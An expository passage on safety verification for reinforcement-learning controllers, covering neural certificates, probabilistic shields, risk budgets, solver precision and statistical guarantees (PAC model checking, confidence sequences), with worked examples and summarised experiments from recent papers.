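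For a neural controller, people rarely know a formula for V, so a second neural network learns it. A checker then tests the conditions, and any violations go back into training. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that trains the controller and the certificate together in this alternating way. Joint training helps because many existing networks are not safe enough to have a good certificate. According to *Training with Hard Constraints*, engineers otherwise have to retrain the controller repeatedly without knowing what to improve.

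The conditions must hold at infinitely many points, so testing sampled points can't prove them. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) instead bounds the network's outputs over whole ranges of inputs. It applies this method to a pendulum with a neural controller, among other systems. The number of checks grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 ranges per variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 checks, and a cart and pole with four needs 100 million.

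High safety levels make the check harder still. Proving a risk of at most 0.001 requires V to rise from 1 at the start to 1,000 in the unsafe states, and a function that steep needs finer ranges. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) therefore learns the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 6.9.

Since a certificate of this kind gives only an upper bound, a failed search for one doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. The training may have failed, or the ranges may have been too coarse. Some related methods give both upper and lower bounds. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) bounds the expected total reward of neural controllers whose observations are perturbed, and its bounds closely enclosed the results of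 simulations. But a bound on the expected reward is not a bound on the risk, because a controller can earn a high average reward and still crash occasionally.

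## Theorems and experiments on shields

If a trained network is too risky, engineers can retrain it or add a shield, which blocks or replaces some of its actions at run time. The shield looks up each action's risk in a table that a solver filled in beforehand and compares it with a limit. It works with any policy, even a network that is still in training and tries many bad actions.

A *pre-shield* gives the network a list of permitted actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the network choose freely and replaces a blocked action with a permitted one. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, post-shields work with any learning algorithm, but the replacements can bias what the network learns. Pre-shields need an algorithm that can learn from a restricted list.

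### Classical and probabilistic shields

A *classical shield* permits an action only if the controller can still avoid the unsafe states with certainty afterwards. The controller keeps this ability after every permitted action, so the total risk is 0 whichever permitted actions the network picks.

Sometimes no action passes this test. In the chase round the pillar, dashing has a risk of 0.3, and dodging has a risk of 0.2 because the pursuer can lunge, so a classical shield would permit neither. *Probabilistic shields* therefore allow actions with some risk. They usually define the risk of an action as the probability of harm if the controller takes the action once and then plays as safely as possible.

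The simplest rule permits every action whose risk is at most a fixed limit. If no action qualifies, the shield permits only the actions with the lowest risk. A *δ-shield* instead permits an action if its risk times δ, a number between 0 and 1, is at most the lowest risk in that state. With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk. In the chase, this shield would permit the dash, since its risk of 0.3 is less than twice the 0.2 risk of dodging.

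### How a solver's error reaches the shield

Suppose a robot can take a tunnel or a ramp. On the ramp it crashes with probability 0.01 and is otherwise safe. The tunnel leads into the chain with n = 10 on which the usual stopping rule fails. With a tolerance of 0.001, the shield's table looks like this:

| Action | True risk | Usual stopping rule | Upper bound from interval iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
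| Tunnel | 0.5 | 0.000977 | 0.5005 |
| Ramp | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the limit is 0.1, a shield using the usual rule permits both actions, although the tunnel is five times as dangerous as the limit allows. A shield using the upper bounds blocks the tunnel.

A stricter limit makes the first shield worse. At a limit of 0.005, it permits only the tunnel, so a network that would always have taken the ramp has its crash risk raised from 0.01 to 0.5. If the shield uses the upper bounds instead, neither action meets this limit, and it falls back on the ramp, which has the smaller bound.

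Upper bounds are also inexact, but with a fixed limit the error can only make the shield too strict. For example, if the precision gap is 0.001 and the limit is 0.1, the shield may block an action whose true risk is 0.0995. A δ-shield compares two computed numbers, the action's risk and the lowest risk in the state. To be cautious, it needs an upper bound on the first and a lower bound on the second, because overstating the lowest risk would let more actions through.

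### Why a limit on each action is not enough

Suppose a delivery robot has to pass ten road crossings. At each one it can wait for a gap in the traffic, which is safe, or go at once, which causes a collision with probability 0.1. Since the robot could wait at every later crossing, going at once has a risk of exactly 0.1. A shield with a limit of 0.1 therefore permits it at all ten crossings. A network that never waits has a total risk of

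$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.651$$

Each entry in the table assumes that the robot plays safely from then on, but the shield does not enforce this. Solver error is not involved. For ten crossings, a limit of about 0.0105 per action would keep the total risk below 0.1, but the right limit depends on how many risks the robot can take. If the route never ends, the total risk can reach 1 under any positive limit per action.

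*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* applies a fixed limit to each action and states that the shield provably enforces it. The shield provably keeps the total risk within that limit only if the limit is 0 and the robot starts in a state with risk 0.

### A sound shield from an inductive upper bound

One can limit the total risk by comparing each action with an inductive upper bound U, an assignment of numbers that no Bellman update raises. For an action a in state s, let

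$$U(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a,s')\,U(s')$$

In each of the controller's states, the shield permits the actions with U(s,a) ≤ U(s). At least one action qualifies, because otherwise a Bellman update would raise U(s). In the adversary's states, every action satisfies the same inequality for the same reason.

So whatever the network and the adversary do, U never rises on average from one move to the next. Since U is 1 at unsafe states and never negative, the total risk is at most U(start), as with the certificates for a fixed policy. This bound holds even if the network randomises, uses memory or changes during training, and even if the adversary knows everything that has happened so far.

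The choice of U determines both the guarantee and the freedom that the network keeps. All of the following are inductive upper bounds for the ten crossings:

| U at the crossings | Where the robot may go at once | Guaranteed total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 at all ten | nowhere | 0 |
| 0.1 at the first, 0 at the others | first crossing | at most 0.1 |
| 0.1 at all ten | last crossing | at most 0.1 |
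| 1 − 0.9ᵏ with k crossings left | everywhere | at most 0.651 |

In the chase, a bound of 0.21 in both states blocks the dash, so the trained network must always dodge and its worst-case risk falls from 0.3 to 0.2. A bound of 0.3 permits the dash and leaves the risk at 0.3.

The proof needs neither a lower bound nor a small precision gap. But a very tight U permits only the safest actions or those very close to them, so the network has little choice. A designer who wants to use the whole limit must decide in advance where the robot may take risks.

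### Risk budgets

A policy can also make that decision itself. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number to each state, the *budget*, which is the risk that the policy may still take. At the start it equals the limit. With every choice of action, the policy also assigns a budget to each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

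1. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at most the current budget.
2. No state gets a budget below its inductive upper bound U.

The second condition ensures that the controller can always continue within its budget. An unsafe state has U = 1, so it uses up a budget of 1. The paper proves that the total risk stays within the limit, using an argument like the one above but with the budget in place of U.

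At the crossings, a robot with a budget of 0.1 can use it all by going at once, or wait and keep it for later. It can also toss a coin at the first crossing and go at once only on heads. This uses 0.05 of the budget, and if there is no collision, the robot has (0.1 − 0.05)/0.95 ≈ 0.053 left.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues computed U by interval iteration and did not need to collapse any end components, because all of them were trivial. They tested the shield on six tasks with 81 to more than 100,000 states and risk limits from 0.001 to 0.05, and the agents stayed safe throughout training. A finite set of runs can hardly confirm a risk of 0.001, so the theorem is better evidence of safety. The experiments mainly show that shielded agents can still learn. On the bomb-avoidance and bridge-crossing tasks, the agents reached the highest possible reward or came close. They learned much more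 slowly when the direct route ran through lava and they had to find a detour.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to an adversary that picks the transition probabilities. The first condition must hold for the adversary's worst choice, and the limit holds against every adversary. The paper leaves stochastic games to future work, but its definitions already cover turn-based games. In each of the adversary's states, the controller has a single dummy action, and the set of distributions the adversary can pick from contains one for each of its actions in the game.

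The same paper also calculates what a loose upper bound costs. Let p be the limit, g the largest difference between U and the exact value in any state, and B a bound on the size of the total reward. Compared with the best safe policy, the shield then costs at most

$$2B\cdot\frac{g}{g+p-U(\text{start})}$$

in reward. For p = 0.1 and g = 0.001, this is about 4% of B if U(start) is 0.05. If U(start) is 0.099, the bound rises to B and says very little, but reducing g to 0.00001 lowers it to 2% of B. The precision gap therefore affects how well the robot can do its job, especially when the limit is barely achievable, but not whether it is safe. The paper's description of its implementation names robust value iteration as the solver and gives no stopping rule. That matters because value iteration from below would not produce the upper bound that the proof requires.

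### No shield is both safe and maximally permissive

Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with one that is already safe. A classical shield does both if the limit is 0. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that doing both is impossible in general for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, even with exact values and no adversary.

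In the five-state counterexample, a lift takes a robot to the left or right room with probability 1/2 each. In either room the robot can wait, which is safe, or jump, which always ends in a crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 0.5.

| Policy | Left room | Right room | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | jump | wait | 0.5 |
| B | wait | jump | 0.5 |
| C | jump | jump | 1 |

Suppose the robot is in the left room and its policy proposes to jump. If the shield blocks the jump, it interferes with policy A, which is safe, so it has to permit the jump. It also has to permit a jump in the right room, because blocking it would interfere with policy B, which is also safe. But then it never interferes with policy C, which is certain to crash. For other limits, Heck and colleagues adjust the probabilities to create the same conflict.

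The cause is that a shield, by definition, receives only the history of the current run and the policy's current choice, not what the policy would have done in the other room. A verifier with access to the whole network can compute the network's total risk and reject only policy C. During training, however, it would have to repeat the computation after every update.

Risk budgets get around the theorem by requiring more information from the policy. Before the lift moves, policy A must assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, and policy B must do the reverse. Policy C would need a budget of 1 for each room, and the average of 1 exceeds the limit.

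### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

If the policy declares no budgets, a shield has to fill in the missing information. Heck and colleagues compare several ways to do this.

An *optimistic shield* counts only the extra risk on the path taken so far, as if the policy would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. Each choice adds the probability of reaching that point times how much the choice raises the risk above the lowest possible. The shield permits choices until the sum would exceed the limit minus the lowest possible risk at the start. It never interferes with a safe policy. In the lift example, a jump in either room adds 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit, so the shield also permits policy C.

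A *pessimistic shield* computes risk as if the policy would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It permits a risky choice only once the policy has been cautious enough along the current path to offset that assumed danger. This always keeps the total risk within the limit, but the shield permits no jump in either room. At the ten crossings with a limit of 0.1, the optimistic shield lets the robot go at once at the first crossing, while the pessimistic shield does not allow this until the last.

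A *saturated shield* is safe, but would become unsafe if it permitted any additional policy. In the lift example, one saturated shield permits jumps only in the left room and another only in the right. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no algorithm that produces a complete one. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a list of choices from recorded runs, permitting each choice if the worst case over everything permitted would stay within the limit. The result depends on the order of the list, since permitting a jump on the left rules out permitting one on the right.

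The list can come from a log (*offline*) or grow after every run (*online*). The online version must not change the shield during a run. If it did, it could permit the jump on whichever side the robot goes. The robot would then crash in every run, even though each change would look safe by itself.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models with 15 to about 87,000 states, using a greedy, a timid and a random agent and three limits for each model. The *additive* δ-shield in their comparison limits the difference from the lowest risk instead of the ratio. In this selection of their results, each cell gives the total risk and the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted:

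| Task and agent | Risk without a shield | Limit | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.479 | 0.05 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.050, 85% |
| Small drone model, greedy | 0.240 | 0.2 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Small drone model, random | 0.962 | 0.05 | 0, 72% | 0.052, 84% | 0, 72% |
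| Large drone model, greedy | 0.912 | 0.2 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |

The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the last row it stayed within the limit and permitted more than the offline shield, but this was not guaranteed in advance. The pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as the classical one, and the optimistic shield was no better than the additive δ-shield. Among the safe shields, those built from recorded choices did best. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. It helped little with the random agent, which rarely repeats a run.

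The online shield was slower than the classical one but handled at least 700 decisions per second. In most cases it was only slightly less permissive than the offline shield, so engineers don't need to collect a log first.

All these shields depend on the lowest possible risk in each state. Heck and colleagues computed it with Storm in under a second, for models that contain no adversary. They describe their methods as standard model checking but don't name a stopping rule. If the computed risks were too low, the offline and online shields could exceed the limit despite the proof. The pessimistic shield also needs the highest possible risk, and underestimating that would be just as harmful.

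### A patrolling pursuer

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tests a shield against an adversary. An agent must cross a grid without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for every step. The opponent follows a fixed route, but the shield is computed from a stochastic game in which the opponent can move freely.

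With a limit of 0, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low. These results are averages over five training runs. The paper suggests that the shield lets the agent concentrate on its task, because it no longer has to learn to escape by trial and error.

The solver was Tempest, which had competed in 2023 without a guarantee. It now has sound methods for games, based on the deflating algorithm of Kelmendi and colleagues, and uses them by default. The paper doesn't give a tolerance. At a limit of 0, the shield is classical, and a graph search can find the permitted actions without a tolerance. The experiment is therefore good evidence for planning against the worst case, but it hardly tests whether a guaranteed gap matters.

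The paper's other experiment has no adversary and tests two shields, which limit the risk of each action to 0.01 and 0.001. The agent walks along a cliff above lava, on tiles where it slips with probability 0.1. With either shield, it earned a high reward early in training and fell only a few times, while the unshielded agent kept falling even after it had learned to reach the goal. Since the limits apply to each action, these results don't bound the total risk of a run.

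### Defending a computer network

In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) use the game behind a shield to judge the design of a computer network. Their network has five machines: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The attacker can spread between linked machines and can destroy a machine no more than twice in total. The defender can inspect, isolate, reconnect and repair machines. At least three machines must stay in operation, and the database and backup server must never both be compromised or destroyed at the same time.

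The game has 150,000 positions and no chance moves. Hsain and Almuhammadi solve it by starting with the set of 100,000 positions that already violate the requirement. They then repeatedly add every attacker position with at least one move into the set and every defender position whose moves all lead into it. After four rounds there is nothing more to add, and the defender can stay safe forever from the remaining 23,730 positions, which include the starting position.

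This calculation is value iteration with only the numbers 0 and 1. In each round, a number either stays the same or changes by 1, so if no number changes, the result is exact. The usual stopping rule is therefore sound for games without chance, and interval iteration is unnecessary.

Hsain and Almuhammadi also trained an attacker and a defender by reinforcement learning, with a shield keeping both inside the safe positions. They measured how many machines stayed clean, meaning that the attacker had not compromised or destroyed them and the defender had not isolated them:

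| Network | Safe positions | Share of defender actions permitted | Clean machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
| More links between machines | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
| No limit on destroying machines | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| Only two machines must stay in operation | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |
| Without a shortcut from gateway to workstation | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |

The defender can meet the safety requirement in all five cases. But the network with more links and the one without the shortcut differ by only 548 safe positions, while their shares of clean machines are 22.7% and 80.7%. A proof that a safe defence exists therefore doesn't show how well the system works while it defends itself. The figures for clean machines are not proven. They depend on what the two players learned in ten training runs, and a better attacker might do more damage.

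### Shields that rely on a learned critic

All the shields described so far require a model. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the solver with a *critic*, a neural network that learns from experience to estimate the lowest cost still achievable after each action. Its shield, ProSh, also gives the policy a budget, but this budget limits the expected discounted cost rather than the probability of harm. When a choice would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest.

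If the critic is off by at most Δ in every state and for every action, and γ is the discount factor for costs, then the expected cost is at most

$$\text{budget}+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.005 can add 1 to the cost, and an error of 0.05 can add 10. In the experiments, the cost limits were 5 and 10.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs per method. ProSh stayed within the cost limits apart from occasional small violations. Only one of the five comparison methods was consistently safe, and it often earned much less reward.

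The bound on the cost has the same form as a guaranteed gap, but nobody knows Δ. Computing Δ requires the true lowest costs, and finding those requires the model that ProSh is meant to do without. A ProSh user can only observe the costs of past runs. Even an accurate critic would not bound the undiscounted risk of a crash.

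## Statistical guarantees when the model is learned from data

For the 21-state chain on which the usual stopping rule fails, interval iteration returned a risk between 0.4995 and 0.5005. This result assumes that every transition probability is exactly 1/2. Suppose an engineer estimated those probabilities from a robot's logs, and that in the nine states on the crash side the true probability of moving on towards the crash is 0.51. An attempt then ends in a crash with probability 0.5 × 0.51⁹ and at the dock with probability 0.5 × 0.50⁹, so the true risk is

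$$\frac{1}{1+(0.50/0.51)^9}\approx 0.544$$

This exceeds the certified upper bound by about 44 times the precision gap, although the solver made no mistake. A smaller gap would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

### Letting nature choose the probabilities

The usual remedy is to replace each estimated probability with an interval that very likely contains the true one. The result is an interval MDP, a kind of *robust MDP*, in which an extra player, nature, picks each action's distribution from a given set. If 𝒫(s,a) is the set for action a in state s, the Bellman equation in a controller state becomes

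$$V(s)=\min_a\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')$$

Nature chooses probabilities that maximize the risk for an upper bound, as in this equation, and minimize it for a lower bound. Its best choice is easy to compute. To maximize the risk, it first gives every successor its lowest allowed probability, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous successor.

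In the chase round the pillar, suppose the probabilities after a lunge and the 0.3 risk of dashing could each be off by 0.02. In the worst case within these bounds, a lunge catches the robot with probability 0.12 instead of 0.1 and still leads back to the start with probability 0.5, so the risk is 0.12/0.5 = 0.24. In the best case, the risk is 0.08/0.5 = 0.16. Dodging is still better than dashing, so the value lies between 0.16 and 0.24 instead of exactly 0.2.

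### How many samples a narrow interval takes

A simple interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If an outcome occurs in a certain share of n independent samples, its true probability is within

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of that share, except with probability at most δ. Halving the width therefore takes four times as many samples.

All the intervals in a model must be right at once. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities (the *union bound*). The chain has 19 states in which play continues, each with two successors, so one interval per state is enough. For 95% confidence overall, each interval can have an error probability of at most 0.05/19. With 10,000 samples per state, c is √(ln 760 / 20,000), or about 0.018.

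The following risks assume that the observed shares are exactly 1/2:

| Samples per state | Error allowed in each probability | Resulting interval for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.090 to 0.910 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.325 to 0.675 |
| 100,000 | 0.0058 | 0.443 to 0.557 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0018 | 0.482 to 0.518 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.00005 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 |

Matching the solver's precision would thus take over a billion samples per state. In this chain, the error in the risk is about ten times the error in each probability, because in the worst case the errors at all ten steps of an attempt shift the risk in the same direction.

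The number of samples needed per transition grows slowly with the number of transitions, since δ appears only inside a logarithm. Splitting the 5% over a million intervals instead of 19 requires 2.6 times as many samples per interval.

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reduces the number of samples in other ways. Because samples from different actions are independent, one can multiply their confidence levels instead of adding their error probabilities, but for the chain this reduces the number of samples by less than 1%. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the Clopper–Pearson interval helps more. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval is specific to yes-or-no outcomes and is much narrower for rare ones. Showing with 95% confidence that a single action fails with probability at most 0.001 takes 3,688 samples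 without a failure using Clopper–Pearson and about 1.8 million using Hoeffding.

In an MDP where one player maximises the probability of reaching a target, the transition probabilities inside an end component don't need to be estimated, because collapsing the component removes them without changing the value. Meggendorfer and colleagues needed up to a hundred times fewer samples with all their improvements combined.

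When the policy and the adversary are both fixed, the system is a Markov chain, and its crash probability can be estimated with less data by simulating complete runs and counting the crashes. With 10,000 runs, this gives the probability to within 0.014 at 95% confidence. An interval model built from the same runs is accurate only to about 0.06, even though it uses every transition. However, the crash count is valid only for the adversary used in those runs. Methods for MDPs and games rely on estimated transition probabilities because these can be reused for every policy the adversary might adopt.

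### Probably approximately correct values for games

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger gave the first such algorithm for stochastic games in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019). PAC stands for *probably approximately correct*. The algorithm returns an interval of a chosen width ("approximately") that contains the value with at least a chosen probability, such as 95% ("probably"). That probability is over the random sampling, so if many teams repeated the whole procedure at 95%, at most 5% of the intervals would miss the value.

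A claim such as "risk at most 0.001 with 95% confidence" therefore contains two probabilities. In the 5% of cases where the sample is unrepresentative, the risk could be anything, so the overall chance of a collision is only known to be at most 0.051. Raising the confidence to 99.99% lowers this bound to 0.0011 and, for the chain, requires less than twice as many samples.

The algorithm alternates between simulating runs and computing bounds. It subtracts c from each transition's observed share to get a lower estimate of its probability. These estimates add up to less than 1, and the algorithm assigns the missing probability to a collision when computing U and to safety when computing L. Suppose an action has led to a collision once and to a safe end four times. At a 10% error probability, the one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives c = 0.48, so the safe end has a probability of at least 0.8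 − 0.48 = 0.32, and U drops to 0.68 after five samples. An earlier method for MDPs would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update on this example.

If the algorithm overlooks an exit from a set of states, it may mistake the set for an end component and deflate it, producing a false upper bound. Ashok and colleagues therefore assume a known minimum p for all nonzero transition probabilities. The probability of missing an exit in n samples of an action is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001 and the allowed error is one in a million, the algorithm must sample each action that seems to stay inside the set at least 13,809 times before deflating it.

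They call this setting the *black box*. In the *grey box*, the algorithm also knows how many successors each action has, so it can tell when it has seen them all. These are the widths of the intervals for the five game problems after 30 minutes:

| Game | States | Grey box | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| cdmsn | 1,240 | 0 | 0.8588 |
| cloud, N = 5 | 8,842 | 0.00031 | 0.0487 |
| mdsm, property 1 | 62,245 | 0.09625 | 1 |
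| mdsm, property 2 | 62,245 | 0.00055 | 1 |
| team formation | 12,476 | 0 | 1 |

A width of 1 means that the algorithm learned nothing. In four of the five cases, the algorithm gets a useful result only if it knows the number of successors. Where the width is 0, the answer must follow from which transitions exist, whatever their probabilities, because no finite sample determines a probability exactly. This was true of 8 of the 16 problems in the full experiment, which also included MDPs.

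The algorithm must also be able to choose the adversary's actions during sampling, or the adversary must play fairly. Otherwise, as Ashok and colleagues point out, the adversary could hold back its best strategy until sampling ends.

### Checking the data more than once

An algorithm that samples until its interval is narrow enough recomputes the interval many times, and each computation adds a chance of error. The 2019 method allows for this by giving the first computation half of the total error probability, the second a quarter, and so on. Most later methods give every computation the full amount. According to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026), this invalidates the later methods' correctness proofs.

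A 95% interval is valid for a number of samples fixed in advance, not for one that depends on the results. If sampling goes on forever, in some cases at least one of the standard intervals is certain to miss the true probability. In practice, Kueffner and colleagues found no existing program based on Hoeffding's inequality that failed reliably, because the inequality gives wider intervals than necessary. The 2019 method has a sound proof, but its published code divided the error probability incorrectly, so its reported intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

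If every round adds the same number of samples, halving the error probability each time makes the logarithm grow as fast as the sample size, so the interval stops shrinking. With 10,000 new samples of a transition per round, c never falls below 0.0059.

Kueffner and colleagues instead use *confidence sequences*, which are sequences of intervals that, with the chosen probability, all contain the true value, however long the sampling lasts. One construction keeps a score for every candidate probability q. Each score starts at 1, and the score of the true probability stays at 1 on average. The probability that this score ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ, by the same argument that bounded the risk of the robot on the cliff. The program can therefore check the scores as often as needed and discard any q whose score exceeds 1/δ.

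Their best method applies such a test directly to the average value of an action's successors, without estimating the individual probabilities. Over a set of MDP benchmarks, it needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while a corrected version of the 2019 method needed 50 times as many. The comparison includes no games, so it doesn't show how much the method would help in models with two opposing players.

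### Shields built from a simulator's samples

A shield computed from estimated probabilities inherits their errors. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, addresses this by combining its risk budgets with Clopper–Pearson intervals. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits keeps the real risk within the limit. If there is 95% confidence that they all do, the guarantee also holds with 95% confidence.

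The method needs a simulator that can sample any action in any state, and either the graph of possible transitions or a minimum transition probability. The experiments use 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. For the colour bomb grid, which has 225 states and five actions, 20,000 samples per action in each state means 22.5 million simulated moves.

| Environment | States the shield uses | Unsafe event | Risk limit |
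|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 1,040 | using the fast download more than 50 times | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, variant | 2,222 | danger level above 20 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb grid | 225 | stepping on a bomb | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb grid, variant | 4,950 | not getting medical help in time after a bomb | 0.01 |
| Pacman | 4,624 | caught by the ghost | 0.05 |
| Slippery Pacman | 4,624 | caught by the ghost | 0.5 |

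The robust shields met the limits in the tests. With few samples they were cautious, and the agents' returns were lower. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could guarantee meeting the limit. As the number of samples increased, the returns approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often gave higher returns early on, but it frequently broke the limit with small and medium-sized samples.

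As in the earlier tests of risk budgets, the measured safety is weaker evidence than the theorem. Four of the six limits allow failure in half of all runs. Each safety figure comes from 15 test episodes from each of three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the average risk is below about 0.064, which is not enough to confirm a limit of 0.05 or 0.01. The comparison with the shield based on exact shares is more informative because it shows that ignoring sampling error can do visible harm.

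### Shields that learn during operation

Often there is no simulator that can start in any chosen state, so the agent has to gather data while it operates. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assuming that the graph is known and that the probabilities never change. Every 1,000 episodes, their program updates its intervals from the agent's experience and computes a new shield. The shield permits an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 moves is at most 0.05. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose risk is within 0.01 of the safest action's.

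Their default intervals start from a guess and narrow as data arrive, but carry no statistical guarantee. They also test PAC intervals, but these divide the error probability among transitions and not among the repeated updates, so the objection of Kueffner and colleagues applies. The agent also takes a random action with probability 0.05 on every move, even one the shield would block. Without this exception, the agent could stay confined to the first acceptable route and never collect the data that would show another to be safe.

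These are averages over 100 repetitions with the default settings. The risks are those of the final policies, computed on the true model:

| Environment | States | Return | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the agent earned 9.57 at the crossroads with a risk of 40.1%, and 30.35 in the gravity environment with a risk of 99.2%. In the gravity environment, the shield clearly reduces risk, but it also lowers the reward considerably. A shield given the true probabilities did better there, with a return of 19.86 and a risk of 4.5%, so much of the lost reward comes from uncertainty about those probabilities.

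In the aircraft environment, cautious intervals backfired. The agent's first route was imperfect, but frequent use had narrowed its intervals, so it looked safer than routes the agent had hardly tried, and the shield kept the agent on that route. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the risk from 8.3% to 12.9%.

The 100-move horizon also matters, because one road at the crossroads carries a small risk on each of 100 steps. A shield that looked ahead 75 moves or fewer let the agent take that road, with a risk of 40.1%, however good the estimates were.

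### Missing states and transitions

The intervals account for sampling error in the model's probabilities, assuming the model's structure is right. Even narrow intervals can be misleading if the model leaves out something that affects what happens next.

Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.02 on a dry floor and 0.32 on a wet one, and the floor is wet one day in ten. A model that does not record the weather has a slip probability of 0.05, which can be estimated to any precision by sampling over many days. If three slips in a row cause a crash, the model puts the probability of a crash in three given moves at 0.05³ = 0.000125. The true probability is 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.32³ ≈ 0.0033, about 26 times as high, because slips cluster on wet days. More data would only narrow the interval around the model's incorrect crash probability. Kueffner and colleagues note that all the sampling methods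 they discuss assume the system's exact state is visible.

A transition that never occurred in the samples is a problem even when the states are right. If a robot circles a pillar 10,000 times without falling, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of a fall is still 0.00037 per circuit. The risk over 100 circuits is then at most 0.036, but over unlimited circuits the bound is 1, since any positive probability per circuit eventually leads to a fall. Only outside knowledge, such as the graph or a minimum transition probability, can exclude the missing transition. The same applies to samples from a simulator, which show only the transitions that its programmers included.

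### A changing environment

Suppose a robot slips in 500 of 10,000 moves, and then its tyres wear down and the slip probability doubles to 0.10. After another 1,000 moves with 100 slips, the pooled share of slips is 0.055, and the 95% Hoeffding interval, from 0.042 to 0.068, excludes the current probability. The large amount of old data makes this error harder to notice. Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work.

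A robust model can cover such changes if the engineer deliberately widens the intervals. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, nature may pick a different distribution after every history, so the shield's guarantee holds under any change that stays inside the sets. An interval from 0.04 to 0.12 would cover both the new and the worn tyres. But the engineer has to justify the 0.12 from knowledge of tyres, because it can't be derived from samples collected with new ones.

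### An adversary with actions the model lacks

Suppose the pursuer in the chase also carries a net. If the robot dodges, the net catches it with probability 0.6, and the robot docks with probability 0.4. The policy of always dodging, certified to have a risk of at most 0.2 in the model, then has a real risk of 0.6. A controller that accounted for the net would dash instead, with a risk of 0.3.

If the pursuer never used the net while the engineers were collecting data, no sample contains it. Knowing a minimum transition probability doesn't help, because it only limits how rare an outcome of a known action can be. Kueffner and colleagues point out that a single unseen action can completely change the value and make even PAC guarantees impossible.

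The list of the adversary's actions therefore has to come from an analysis of what the opponent could physically or technically do. If it is unclear whether the opponent can take an action, the verifier can include it. Adding actions can only raise the value of the game, so the upper bound remains valid if the real opponent is weaker. However, the controller may then have to give up performance to guard against attacks that the opponent cannot make.
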